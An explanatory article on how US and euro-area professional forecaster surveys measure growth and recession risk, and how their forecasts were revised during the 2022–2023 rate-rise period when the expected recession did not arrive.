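# How Professional Forecasters Revise Growth and Recession Forecasts After Shocks

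## What do the surveys ask, and how is a consensus made?

Professional forecasters are economists whose jobs include predicting economy-wide figures such as output, unemployment and inflation. Most work for banks, consultancies, universities or trade associations. Since the 1940s, newspapers, professional societies and central banks have polled them regularly and published a consensus forecast, which is a summary of the answers, usually the median or mean. Growth in real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, adjusted for inflation, gets the most attention, followed by the chance that GDP will shrink.

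Panels revise these forecasts after unexpected events such as a war or a jump in interest rates. It is hard to judge how well they do it without knowing exactly which question they were answering. One panel's questionnaire, for example, has no question about the probability of a recession, so the panel's much-quoted recession number is not that probability. The number stood at 47.2% in the last quarter of 2022, according to the market commentary Yardeni QuickTakes, and the US economy then grew throughout 2023.

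### The Survey of Professional Forecasters

The Philadelphia Fed, one of the twelve regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs the *Survey of Professional Forecasters* (SPF), the oldest quarterly survey of its kind in the United States. According to *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Croushore and Stark, 2019), the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, sent out the first questionnaire in the fourth quarter of 1968. The respondents came from the association's section for business and economic statistics. Victor Zarnowitz of the University of Chicago wrote up the results and studied their accuracy. By early 1990 Zarnowitz had retired, the sponsors had lost interest and the survey had stopped. Dean Croushore, then an economist at the Philadelphia Fed, had just used the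 data in a research project, and the bank took the survey over.

The Philadelphia Fed took over too late to run the survey for the second quarter of 1990, so it mailed that form with the next one and asked people to fill it in only if they had a written record of their forecasts from three months earlier. Nine people filled it in, according to the bank's *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation*. Each forecaster has an identification number, but according to the manual, the same number may have passed from one person to another in the early surveys, before 1990. Those numbers may therefore not reliably track individuals from one survey to the next.

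The Philadelphia Fed's panel is small, with 37 forecasters in the *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), 33 in the *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) and 32 in the *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026). The August list of participants includes economists at Morgan Stanley, Visa, the University of Michigan and the Plastics Industry Association, but readers can't see who made which forecast. Croushore and Stark say this is because research on surveys that print names next to forecasts suggests that some forecasters use extreme numbers to get publicity.

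The survey's timing determines which news forecasters can use. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency that computes GDP, publishes its first estimate for a quarter about a month after the quarter ends. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the questionnaire goes out that same day, the deadline falls about ten days later, and the results appear about three days after that. So a panel answering in mid-August has a first estimate for April to June and is halfway through the earliest quarter it has to forecast. The panel can also use the monthly employment report, which almost always comes out between the mailing and the deadline. Most answers arrive in the last few days, but the staff don't record when each forecaster settled on a number. If a shock hits in the week of the deadline, some of the answers in the average may therefore predate it, with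 no way to identify them.

### The questionnaire

Each panelist predicts the level of real GDP in the current quarter and in each of the next four. Panelists may send growth rates instead, which the staff convert to levels, but about 70 to 80% sent levels between 1992 and 2024. Panelists also predict average GDP for the current calendar year and the next three.

A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the period it describes. The panel forecasts each quarter in five successive surveys, as the horizon shrinks from four quarters to zero. A revision is the difference between two successive forecasts of the same quarter. The horizon also shrinks for calendar-year forecasts. All four surveys of 2026 include questions about growth in 2026, and by the last one, three quarters of the year are over. Forecasting "this year" is therefore far easier in November than in February.

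Panelists also divide 100 percentage points among eleven ranges of growth for each calendar year. The outermost ranges are now growth of 16% or more and a fall of more than 12%. They were growth of 6% or more and a fall of more than 3% until the staff widened them in the second quarter of 2020, during the first months of the pandemic. The ranges refer to growth in average GDP from one year to the next. The probability that a panelist puts below zero is therefore the probability of a fall in GDP for the year as a whole, which happens less often than a fall in a single quarter.

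For recessions the important item is a set of five probabilities. Each panelist estimates how likely it is that real GDP will be lower in the current quarter than in the quarter before, then does the same for each of the next four quarters. In symbols, with $X_t$ for real GDP in the quarter of the survey, the five answers are

$$P(X_t < X_{t-1}),\quad P(X_{t+1} < X_t),\quad \ldots,\quad P(X_{t+4} < X_{t+3}).$$

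The Philadelphia Fed publishes the panel's mean probability for each quarter as the risk of a negative quarter. A decline of any size counts, even a tenth of a percent, regardless of what happens in the following quarter.

In September 2002 David Leonhardt, a reporter at the *New York Times*, gave the name "anxious index" to one of the five probabilities, the one for the quarter immediately after the survey. The Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index* has the series back to 1968. In the survey for the fourth quarter of 2025 the index stood at 24.0%, so panelists on average saw roughly a one-in-four chance of a decline in the first quarter of 2026. The index covers only that one quarter. Croushore and Stark give the example of a forecaster who expects a recession later in the year and answers 20% for the current quarter, then 40, 60, 80 and 90% for the next four. Only the 40% counts toward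 the anxious index, even though the forecaster is close to certain of a decline within a year.

### Three ways to state growth

Forecasters and statistical agencies express GDP growth in at least three ways, and the same economy can look quite different in each.

Annualised quarterly growth is the usual one in the United States. It compares a quarter with the quarter before and states how much GDP would grow over a year at that pace:

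$$g_t = 100\left[\left(\frac{X_t}{X_{t-1}}\right)^4 - 1\right].$$

A quarter in which GDP falls by 0.5% therefore appears in the headlines as a fall of about 2%. Annual-average growth compares the average level of GDP over the four quarters of a year with the average for the previous year. The SPF uses this measure for its annual GDP forecasts and the eleven ranges. Fourth-quarter-over-fourth-quarter growth compares the last quarter of a year with the last quarter of the year before. The SPF uses it for annual inflation, and Federal Reserve policymakers use it for their GDP projections.

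Suppose GDP is 100, 101, 102 and 103 in the four quarters of one year and stays at 103 throughout the next. In the second year, annualised quarterly growth and fourth-quarter-to-fourth-quarter growth are both zero. Annual-average growth is 1.5%, because the average rises from 101.5 to 103, even though all the growth happened the year before. Similarly, a slump that begins in October barely lowers annual-average growth for that year and mostly affects the next year's figure. A small revision late in the year to that year's annual forecast therefore does not prove that forecasters dismissed a shock.

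### Medians for growth, means for probabilities

The Philadelphia Fed releases both medians and means for most variables, but the headline numbers follow a fixed pattern. Growth forecasts rest on medians and probabilities are means. These are the results of August 2026 next to those of May:

| Quarter | Median growth forecast, May (%) | Median growth forecast, August (%) | Mean risk of a negative quarter, May (%) | Mean risk of a negative quarter, August (%) |
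|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 Q3 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 25.1 | 13.3 |
| 2026 Q4 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 24.5 | 20.0 |
| 2027 Q1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 25.7 | 21.5 |
| 2027 Q2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 23.0 | 22.0 |
| 2027 Q3 | – | 2.2 | – | 20.8 |

Between May and August, the panel raised its forecast for growth in the fourth quarter of 2026 by 0.7 points. It expected growth of at least 2% in every quarter, but put the chance of a decline at about one in five for each quarter from late 2026 onwards. The growth path is the middle of what the panel thinks could happen and the probabilities describe the lower tail, so a consensus path can show growth in every quarter even when the panel thinks a decline is possible.

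One pessimist can shift a mean without shifting a median. If one of 32 panelists raises a probability from 10 to 90%, the mean rises by 2.5 percentage points. If someone already below the median cuts a growth forecast from 1% to minus 5%, the median does not change. A mean also hides the spread of answers. In the *Wall Street Journal*'s January 2026 survey, the average probability of a recession was 27%, but individual answers ranged from 1 to 90%, according to the blog EconomicGreenfield (2026).

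The SPF's staff take the median of the predicted levels for each quarter and then compute growth from one median to the next, so the official figure is not the median of the panelists' growth rates. Suppose forecaster A predicts GDP of 100 this quarter and 102 next quarter, B predicts 101 and 101.5, and C predicts 102 and 102.2. The median levels are 101 and 102, which makes consensus growth for the next quarter 4.0% at an annual rate. The forecasters' own annualised rates are 8.2%, 2.0% and 0.8%, with a median of 2.0%. This example is deliberately extreme, and the gap should be much smaller with thirty forecasters. It practically disappears for the current quarter, since nearly all panelists start from the same published level.

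### Which GDP figure counts

The BEA revises its estimates as fuller data come in, so a past quarter has several growth estimates, each with its own date, which economists call data vintages. For the third quarter of 2026, the BEA estimated annualised growth of 3.4% in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). It raised the estimate to 4.3% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published on 25 November, mostly because investment and consumer spending had been stronger than the early data suggested.

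A forecast error is the realised value minus the forecast. In August, the SPF panel had predicted 2.5% growth for that quarter. Its error was +0.9 points against the first estimate and +1.8 against the second, so the data revision alone doubled the error in a few weeks. When growth is close to zero, a revision of that size can change whether the quarter counts as negative.

Data vintages also complicate comparisons between panels. Chinn's *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (2026) reports that the November round of the SPF again forecast continued growth and a low risk of decline. In early December a different panel forecast similar growth, but the chart in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) shows that it projected a higher level of GDP. The later projection started from the revised third-quarter figure.

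### A negative quarter, two negative quarters, a recession

A committee of the NBER dates US recessions, and government statisticians keep no separate chronology. The rule that two consecutive quarters of falling GDP make a recession has no official standing in the United States, as the BEA points out. The committee looks for a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It weighs depth, breadth and duration together, so an extreme reading on one can make up for a weaker reading on another. It relies mostly on monthly data for employment, real personal income excluding government transfers, consumer spending, sales and industrial production. A recession runs from the month after a peak in activity to the month of the trough.

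The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* gives examples of how a recession differs from two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. In 2001 the committee identified a recession even though GDP never fell for two quarters in a row. In 2020 it identified one that lasted only two months, because the drop was so deep and widespread. Two slightly negative quarters, however, might not be enough if employment and incomes held up. The SPF probabilities concern only a single negative quarter, which does little to establish a recession.

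The committee also deliberately waits to announce peaks and troughs until it is sure and the first data revisions are in. It has announced peaks 4 to 12 months after the fact and troughs 8 to 21 months after. It dated the last peak before the financial crisis to December 2007 and announced this on 1 December 2008. In the summer of 2008, forecasters were still estimating the odds of a recession that had already begun. The monthly data don't help much at the time either, because the first releases are often noisy, incomplete and open to heavy revision, according to a Philadelphia Fed article on recognising recessions as they happen.

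### The other panels

The Livingston Survey is older than the SPF. Joseph Livingston, a newspaper columnist, started it in 1946, and the Philadelphia Fed now runs it each June and December. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Predict Steady Real GDP Growth and Steady Unemployment Rate* (2026) reports the median forecasts of 17 economists. The newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* (1976) polls more than 50 business economists every month. Its editors have also collected estimates of the odds of a recession within the next 12 months, as in the survey reported in IBTimes' *Chances of recession rise in Blue Chip forecast*. The *Wall Street Journal* asks academic, financial and business economists each quarter about the odds of a recession in the next 12 months.

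The National Association for Business Economics (NABE) runs several surveys. Its *Outlook Survey Results* (2025) draws on 40 forecasters and belongs to a series that goes back to 1965. In September, 151 members answered its *Economic Policy Survey* (2026). Members have said in the policy survey when they expect the next NBER-dated recession to start. The *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School also ask macroeconomists for a starting date, and Booth's Kent Clark Center (2026) received 47 responses in June.

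The two main sources outside the United States are Consensus Economics, a London firm that polls banks and research institutes country by country, and the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters (the ECB SPF). The ECB (2026) published the survey's latest round on 30 October.

| Survey | Frequency | Panel | Recession question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | Quarterly | 32 to 37 forecasters in 2026 | Probability that real GDP falls, for each of five quarters |
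| Livingston | Twice a year | 17 economists in June 2026 | None |
| Blue Chip | Monthly | About 50 business economists | Odds of a recession within 12 months |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Quarterly | 74 economists in January 2026 | Probability of a recession within 12 months |
| NABE policy survey | Twice a year | 151 members in September 2026 | Period in which the next recession starts |
| Consensus Economics | Monthly | Banks and institutes in many countries | No standing question |
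| FT-Booth | About every three months | 47 macroeconomists in June 2026 | Starting quarter of the next recession |
| ECB SPF | Quarterly | Financial and other institutions in Europe | No standing question; probability ranges for annual growth |

These eight surveys are not independent samples of opinion, because some of their panels overlap. Of the 27 entries on the Livingston list of June 2026, eleven also appear on the SPF list of August, among them Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics and Matthew Luzzetti of Deutsche Bank. Agreement between two panels is weaker evidence when they share members.

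### Why the recession numbers do not line up

The anxious index and the *Wall Street Journal*'s recession probability measure different things, although news reports often treat them as equivalent. The anxious index is the probability of any decline in a single quarter, while the *Journal*'s figure is the probability of a serious downturn at some point in a year. In July 2026 the newspaper's panel put the chance of a recession within 12 months at 25%, according to Econbrowser's *GDP's Trajectory* (2026). In August the anxious index was 20.0%. The *Journal*'s longer window raises its probability but its stricter definition lowers it, and the net effect varies from one survey to the next.

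The SPF's quarterly probabilities of a fall in GDP are only loosely connected to the probability of a recession. In August 2026 the panel's mean probabilities for the four quarters after the survey were 20.0, 21.5, 22.0 and 20.8%. The chance of at least one negative quarter among the four must be at least 22.0%, the largest of these. It would be exactly that if the panelists had in mind one bad scenario in which GDP falls in quarter after quarter. The chance can't exceed the sum of the four, 84.3%, which would be right if a decline in one quarter ruled out a decline in the others. If declines were independent, it would be about 61%. Bad quarters tend to cluster, so the true figure is probably well below 61%, but it can't be calculated from the published averages. Even if it could, a negative quarter is not the same as an NBER recession, so the chance of a recession would still have to be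 estimated from it.

Counting the forecasters who predict a recession can give a much lower estimate of its probability than averaging the probabilities they report. In January, the mean probability was 27%, but only two of 74 respondents (about 3%) predicted two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, as Econbrowser's *WSJ Economic Survey* noted. In the July survey, only one respondent did.

Questions about when the next recession will start measure the share of respondents who choose each period, not the probability they assign to it. In the February 2026 policy survey of NABE (2026), 13% of respondents expected the next recession to start in the second half of that year, and 45% chose the second half of 2027 or later. If every respondent had believed that there was a 40% chance of a recession starting in late 2026 and a 60% chance of a later start, the share choosing late 2026 would have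 been zero.

Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer than comparing levels across different questions. The *Wall Street Journal*'s 12-month probability fell from 33% to 25% between April and July 2026, and the anxious index fell from 25.1% to 20.0% between May and August. Both panels had become less worried, although the two measures cannot be converted into each other.

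## What did forecasters expect in 2022, and what happened?

In February 2022 the SPF panel expected the US economy to grow by 2.7% in 2023. By November it expected 0.7%, and it put the chance of a fall in GDP at nearly one half for every quarter of 2023. GDP then rose in all four quarters, and the BEA's first estimate of growth for the year was 2.5%.

The table below shows the forecast in eight rounds of the survey. The federal funds rate is the overnight interest rate that the Fed targets. The GDP column gives the BEA's first published figure for the latest quarter available to the panelists.

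| SPF round | Federal funds range (%) | Latest GDP growth (%, annual rate) | Median growth forecast for 2023 (%) | Mean risk of a fall, current quarter (%) | Mean risk of a fall, next quarter (anxious index, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 0–0.25 | 6.9 (2021 Q4) | 2.7 | 20.3 | 14.8 |
| May 2022 | 0.75–1.00 | −1.4 (2022 Q1) | 2.3 | 19.6 | 19.7 |
| August 2022 | 2.25–2.50 | −0.9 (2022 Q2) | 1.3 | 33.9 | 36.0 |
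| November 2022 | 3.75–4.00 | 2.6 (2022 Q3) | 0.7 | 36.3 | 47.2 |
| February 2023 | 4.50–4.75 | 2.9 (2022 Q4) | 1.3 | 40.4 | 42.4 |
| May 2023 | 5.00–5.25 | 1.1 (2023 Q1) | 1.3 | 38.8 | 45.2 |
| August 2023 | 5.25–5.50 | 2.4 (2023 Q2) | 2.1 | 21.7 | 34.4 |
| November 2023 | 5.25–5.50 | 4.9 (2023 Q3) | 2.4 | 31.8 | 40.9 |

Advisor Perspectives' *First Quarter 2023 Economic Review and Forecast* (2023) described the Fed's rate rises as one of the fastest series in history. The growth forecast fell as rates rose in 2022 but recovered in 2023 while rates were still rising. The table can't show how much of the fall the Fed caused, because high inflation, the war in Ukraine and two weak GDP reports came in the same months.

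### February to August 2022

The 36 panelists of the *First Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) had few worries about the year ahead. They expected annualised growth of 2.8% in the first quarter of 2023 and consumer price inflation of 3.8% during 2022. They put the chance of a fall in GDP at 20.3% for the current quarter and lower for each later quarter they forecast. They made these forecasts shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

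By May the median inflation forecast for 2022 had jumped to 6.1%. In the *Second Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022), the panel cut its growth forecast for 2022 from 3.7 to 2.5%, but its forecast for 2023 only from 2.7 to 2.3%. Although the BEA had just reported that GDP fell in the first quarter, the panel saw only a 19.6% chance of another fall in the second. It raised its estimate of the chance of a fall most for the first quarter of 2023, from 18.1 to 28.2%. Panelists seem to have treated the reported fall as temporary and seen the danger as about a year away.

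In June, the Livingston panel's 18 economists similarly expected growth at an annual rate of 0.5% in the first half of 2022 and 2.1% in the second, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Livingston Survey* (2022).

The largest cut to the 2023 GDP growth forecast came in August, when the SPF panel lowered it by one percentage point to 1.3%. The *Third Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) put the chance of a decline in GDP at about one in three for each of the next five quarters. The same panelists raised their estimate of third-quarter job growth from about 294,000 to 343,000 a month, at a time when GDP and employment were giving conflicting signals.

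### The two negative quarters of 2022

Two weeks before the August round came out, the BEA reported a second consecutive quarterly fall in GDP in *Gross Domestic Product, Second Quarter 2022 (Advance Estimate)* (2022). GDP had fallen at annual rates of 1.6% in the first quarter and 0.9% in the second. In February the SPF panel had forecast growth of 1.8% for the first quarter, and in May it had forecast 2.3% for the second, each time putting the risk of a decline at about 20%.

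In August 2022 the BEA raised its estimate of second-quarter GDP growth to −0.6% in *Gross Domestic Product (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary), Second Quarter 2022* (2022), mostly because consumer spending and inventory investment had been stronger than it first estimated. The annual update a month later, in *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), GDP by Industry, and Corporate Profits (Revised)* (2022), left the first- and second-quarter figures unchanged. Two years later the BEA raised the second-quarter figure by another 0.9 points, to 0.3%, while the first-quarter figure stayed negative. According to its *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024), the second quarter of 2022 was the only quarter from 2019 to 2023 for which the update changed the direction of GDP.

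The official data therefore no longer showed a "technical recession", meaning two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. Axios' *About that 2022 "technical recession"* (2024) called it a statistical illusion. The NBER committee never dated a recession to those months, so the revision did not change the official chronology. It does change how the August 2022 forecasts look, because the panel had cut its forecast by a full point after a run of bad news that included a decline the BEA later revised away. No forecaster could have known that at the time.

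### The November 2022 round

In November the panel gave its lowest forecast for 2023 and its highest probabilities of a decline. The Philadelphia Fed had sent out the questionnaire on 27 October, the day the BEA reported growth of 2.6% for the third quarter, and the last answers arrived by 8 November. In between, the Fed raised its target range by three quarters of a point. The 38 forecasters cut growth in 2023 from 1.3 to 0.7% and growth in 2024 from 2.3 to 1.8%. These are the quarterly results from the full write-up, *Forecasters Predict Lower Growth and Higher Unemployment Rate* (2022):

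| Quarter | Median growth, August (%) | Median growth, November (%) | Mean risk of a fall, August (%) | Mean risk of a fall, November (%) | Median risk of a fall, November (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Q4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 36.0 | 36.3 | 31.5 |
| 2023 Q1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 38.0 | 47.2 | 42.5 |
| 2023 Q2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 36.5 | 49.4 | 45.0 |
| 2023 Q3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 34.1 | 46.1 | 40.0 |
| 2023 Q4 | – | 2.1 | – | 43.5 | 37.0 |

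None of the median growth forecasts was negative. The panel's central forecast was near-stagnation in the first half of 2023 and a recovery in the second, so someone who read only the growth column would not have expected a recession. The risk columns were more alarming. The anxious index was 47.2%, compared with an average of about 18% during the previous expansion.

For the first half of 2023, the growth forecasts are consistent with the estimated chances of a decline. A forecaster who expects growth of 0.2%, and thinks errors in either direction equally likely, should put the chance of a decline slightly below one half. The median growth forecast of 2.1% for the fourth quarter of 2023 is harder to reconcile with the mean 43.5% chance of a decline. Disagreement within the panel explains some of this. Of the thirty members who answered the probability question, thirteen chose 30% or less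 for that quarter and eight chose more than 60%.

The published means were also higher than the typical answer. The median risk never exceeded 45%, and for each quarter of 2023 at least 18 of the 30 panelists put the chance of a decline at 50% or lower, even when the headline was a "near-50 percent chance of a contraction".

Taken together, the four means still amount to a strong prediction. The expected number of negative quarters in 2023 is the sum of the four probabilities, whether or not bad quarters cluster:

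$$0.472 + 0.494 + 0.461 + 0.435 \approx 1.86.$$

The panel expected almost two negative quarters on average, and there were none. One year isn't enough to show that the probabilities were wrong, because a single shock, or the absence of one, affects all four quarters.

The panelists thought a contraction was less likely for the year as a whole. They put the chance that average GDP would be lower in 2023 than in 2022 at 31.5%. They gave only a 9.9% chance to growth of 2.5% or more, the range that actual growth fell in.

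### Building the annual forecast from the quarterly one

The 0.7% forecast for 2023 is for annual-average growth, which depends partly on growth before the year began. It is therefore consistent with quarterly medians of only 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 2.1% at annual rates.

The level of real GDP in the third quarter of 2022, as the panelists saw it, was 20,022 billion dollars at 2012 prices. In *Gross Domestic Product, Third Quarter 2022 (Advance Estimate)* (2022) the BEA had reported growth of 2.6% for that quarter and −0.6% for the one before. Working backwards gives the two earlier levels:

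$$X_{Q2} = \frac{20{,}022}{1.026^{1/4}} \approx 19{,}894, \qquad X_{Q1} = \frac{19{,}894}{0.994^{1/4}} \approx 19{,}924.$$

The panel's median for the fourth quarter was 20,072, and its medians for the four quarters of 2023 were 20,081, 20,092, 20,136 and 20,238. The averages for the two years are then

$$\bar X_{2022} = \frac{19{,}924 + 19{,}894 + 20{,}022 + 20{,}072}{4} = 19{,}978,$$

$$\bar X_{2023} = \frac{20{,}081 + 20{,}092 + 20{,}136 + 20{,}238}{4} \approx 20{,}137,$$

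and annual-average growth is

$$100\left(\frac{20{,}137}{19{,}978} - 1\right) \approx 0.8\%.$$

More than half of this growth came from increases in GDP expected before 2023 started. GDP was expected to end 2022 at 20,072, above its average for that year, so annual-average growth in 2023 would have been almost 0.5% even if GDP had stayed at that level all year. Growth during 2023 itself accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the forecast.

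The published median is slightly lower than 0.8% because the Philadelphia Fed takes it from the panelists' annual averages. The medians of those averages were $19,977 billion for 2022 and $20,109 billion for 2023, which gives growth of 0.66%, or 0.7% after rounding. The average of the quarterly medians is almost the same for 2022 but $28 billion higher for 2023.

Disagreement about timing can produce a gap in this direction. Suppose three forecasters each expect GDP to stay at 100 except for one quarter at 98, which the first expects in Q1, the second in Q2 and the third in Q3. The median for every quarter is then 100, which shows no downturn, although all three forecasters expect one and all three have an annual average of 99.5. Published medians can't prove that this happened in November 2022, but the example shows why a median path without a negative quarter is weak evidence that few panelists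 expected one.

### The other panels and the dissenters

The *Wall Street Journal*'s panel was more pessimistic. Its average probability of a recession within 12 months was 63% in October 2022 and 61% in January 2023, according to EconomicGreenfield's *The January 2023 Wall Street Journal Economic Forecast Survey* (2023). The 71 economists in the January survey expected GDP to grow at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first quarter, shrink by 0.4% in the second, stay flat in the third and grow by 0.6% in the fourth.

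The *Journal*'s figures are averages, so a few very pessimistic answers could have pulled the second-quarter figure below zero, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference from the SPF. The *Journal*'s panel expected GDP at the end of 2023 to be only 0.2% higher than a year earlier, while the SPF's November medians imply 0.8%. The panel was deeply divided on the probability of a recession, with individual estimates ranging from 1% to 99% and averaging 61%.

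NABE polled 51 forecasters between 7 and 18 November, just as the SPF round was closing. They cut their forecast for growth in 2023 from 1.1% to 0.3% and put the odds of a recession that year above 50%, most likely starting in the first quarter (CFO Dive, 2022). Two thirds of them named excessive monetary tightening as the greatest risk. Yet they expected employers to keep adding about 76,000 jobs a month in 2023. Dana Peterson, the Conference Board economist who chaired the survey, said the forecasts were "not really consistent with a recessionary environment". Most of these forecasters evidently expected a shallow downturn.

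Goldman Sachs was the best-known dissenter. Its economists, led by Jan Hatzius, put the chance of a recession within 12 months at 35%, then lowered it to 25% in June 2023 and 20% in July (Daniel, 2023, *Economists were mostly dead wrong about America crashing into recession*). Hatzius is also listed as an SPF participant, so the SPF's averages may well include this more optimistic view. Bank of America's Michael Gapen, by contrast, predicted in the summer of 2022 that a mild recession would begin by the end of that year. A year later, he still expected a recession, but in 2024.

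Daniel also writes that 70% of the economists in a December 2022 Bloomberg poll expected a recession within a year. Bloomberg's headline at the time gave 70% as the chance of a recession, not the share of economists expecting one.

### How the forecasts rose in 2023

The next table gives the SPF's median forecasts for each quarter of 2023, with the BEA's first estimates in the last row. All figures are annualised growth rates in percent.

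| SPF round | 2023 Q1 | 2023 Q2 | 2023 Q3 | 2023 Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 2.8 | – | – | – |
| May 2022 | 2.1 | 2.3 | – | – |
| August 2022 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | – |
| November 2022 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| February 2023 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| May 2023 | – | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.0 |
| August 2023 | – | – | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| November 2023 | – | – | – | 1.3 |
| First BEA estimate | 1.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 3.3 |

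The *First Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023), published in February, was the first in which the median forecast included a negative quarter, a fall of 0.1% in the third quarter. In the same survey, the panel raised its forecast for 2023 growth from 0.7 to 1.3%. More than half of that increase came from growth in late 2022 that the panel had not foreseen. GDP had grown by 2.9% in the last quarter of 2022, when the panel had expected 1.0%. GDP therefore started 2023 about 0.5% higher than expected, which added roughly 0.35 points to annual-average growth in 2023 without any change in expected growth during the year.

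In May 2023 the panel kept its growth forecast for the year at 1.3% but moved the weak quarter from the third to the fourth. The *Second Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023) gives a median forecast of −0.0% for the fourth quarter, a decline that rounds to zero. The mean estimate of the risk that GDP would fall in the third quarter was still 45.2%. Menzie Chinn titled an Econbrowser post "Negative GDP Growth Is Delayed Again" and later wrote of a "receding downturn".

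Other panels expected a clearer downturn in the second half of the year. IBJ's *U.S. economy headed for downturn in second half of 2023, forecasters say* (2023) reports a survey of economists conducted on 12–17 May and includes a prediction by Luke Tilley of Wilmington Trust that higher financing costs and restricted credit would cause a mild recession. In June, the Philadelphia Fed's *Livingston Survey* (2023) forecast growth of −0.7%, at an annual rate, for the second half of 2023, which was higher than its December forecast. The BEA's first estimates for the two quarters average about 4.1%, so the Livingston forecast was almost five percentage points too low, even though it was made shortly before the half-year began.

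The SPF panel became more optimistic in August 2023, when GDP data for the first half of the year were available. In the *Third Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023), it raised its forecast for 2023 growth from 1.3% to 2.1% and lowered its estimate of the risk that GDP would decline in the third quarter from 45.2% to 21.7%. NABE members had also become more optimistic. In December 2022, 58% of respondents saw a more than even chance of a recession in 2023, while in July 2023, 71% put the chance for the next 12 months at 50% or less, according to Daniel. The July figure comes from NABE's survey of business conditions, but the December figure seems to come from its separate outlook survey, so part of the change may be due to different respondents.

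In November, with only weeks of 2023 left, the panel of the *Fourth Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023) raised its growth forecast for the year to 2.4%, after the BEA had reported third-quarter growth of 4.9%. But the panel also raised its estimate of the risk of a decline in GDP, from 37.6 to 40.9% for the first quarter of 2024 and from 35.4 to 40.2% for the second. Three months later it raised its growth forecast for 2024 from 1.7 to 2.4%, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Predict Higher Output Growth and Brighter Labor Market in 2024* (2024). The *Wall Street Journal*'s economists had moved further by October 2023, when a recession was no longer their consensus view, according to the Trust Company of Kansas' *After a Surprising 2023, a Cautiously Optimistic Economic Outlook for 2024*.

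The November 2022 forecast was 1.8 points below the first estimate of 2.5%. By May 2023 the SPF panel had closed a third of that gap, and by August a little over three quarters. Some of the delay was reasonable, because the only GDP figure for 2023 that panelists had in May was the first-quarter estimate of 1.1%, which was half a point above their own forecast but still slow growth. By September the BEA had revised that estimate to 2.2% (*Gross Domestic Product*, 2023).

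Bad data is a less convincing explanation for the errors in current-quarter forecasts, because some monthly figures are already out when the SPF panel answers. The panel's current-quarter forecasts were still too low in all four quarters of 2023, by 0.5, 1.4, 3.0 and 2.0 points against the BEA's first estimates. Four errors in the same direction prove little about forecasters in general, but they show that the pessimism of late 2022 lasted well into 2023.

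### Growth in the first and later estimates

The BEA's 2024 update raised its estimate of growth in 2023 from 2.5 to 2.9%, mainly because of stronger consumer spending and investment, even though it lowered the estimates for the last two quarters to 4.4 and 3.2%. The revision increases the error of the November 2022 forecast from +1.8 to +2.2 points. According to the BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the annual update of September 2026 covered every quarter from the start of 2021, so the 2.9% figure may have changed again.

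The panel's most accurate early forecast for 2023 growth was the one from February 2022, before the invasion of Ukraine and the first rate rise. It was 2.7%, halfway between the first estimate of 2023 growth and the revised estimate from 2024. Luck had a lot to do with this, because the panel was badly wrong about the conditions in which that growth would happen. It expected the economy to grow 3.7% in 2022, but the BEA first estimated growth at 2.1% and later at 2.5%. It also forecast 3.8% inflation for 2022, and by November it had raised that forecast to 7.7%.

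Gross domestic income, another measure of output, was closer to the pessimists' forecasts for a while. It adds up the incomes earned in producing goods and services, and in principle it equals GDP. Until September 2024, the official data showed that it had grown by only 0.4% in 2023 after inflation, close to the SPF's forecast of 0.7% for GDP. That month's update raised the figure to 1.7%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US post pandemic economic growth revised higher in annual update* (2024). In May 2023, Chinn pointed out on Econbrowser that two measures combining income and spending data showed falling output in the last quarter of 2022 and the first of 2023, so a forecaster who expected a recession that spring could cite some official numbers. But the SPF forecast was for GDP, and GDP growth was not near the November forecast in any vintage of the data.

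### The euro area

European forecasters were more accurate. They had started to lower their growth forecasts in April 2022, when respondents to the ECB SPF named the war in Ukraine as the main reason for their revisions, according to Debrecen Sun's *Forecasters cite war in Ukraine as main factor behind macroeconomic forecast revisions* (2022). The respondents expected inflation of 6.0% in 2022 and 2.4% in 2023, and attributed it more to rising costs than to strong demand.

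By the fourth-quarter round of 2022, the ECB SPF panel expected growth of only 0.1% in 2023. It also expected GDP to fall by a cumulative 0.7% over three quarters. That figure is not annualised, as is usual for quarterly changes in Europe. At an annual rate, the fall is about 0.9%, which is worse than anything in the US panel's median path.

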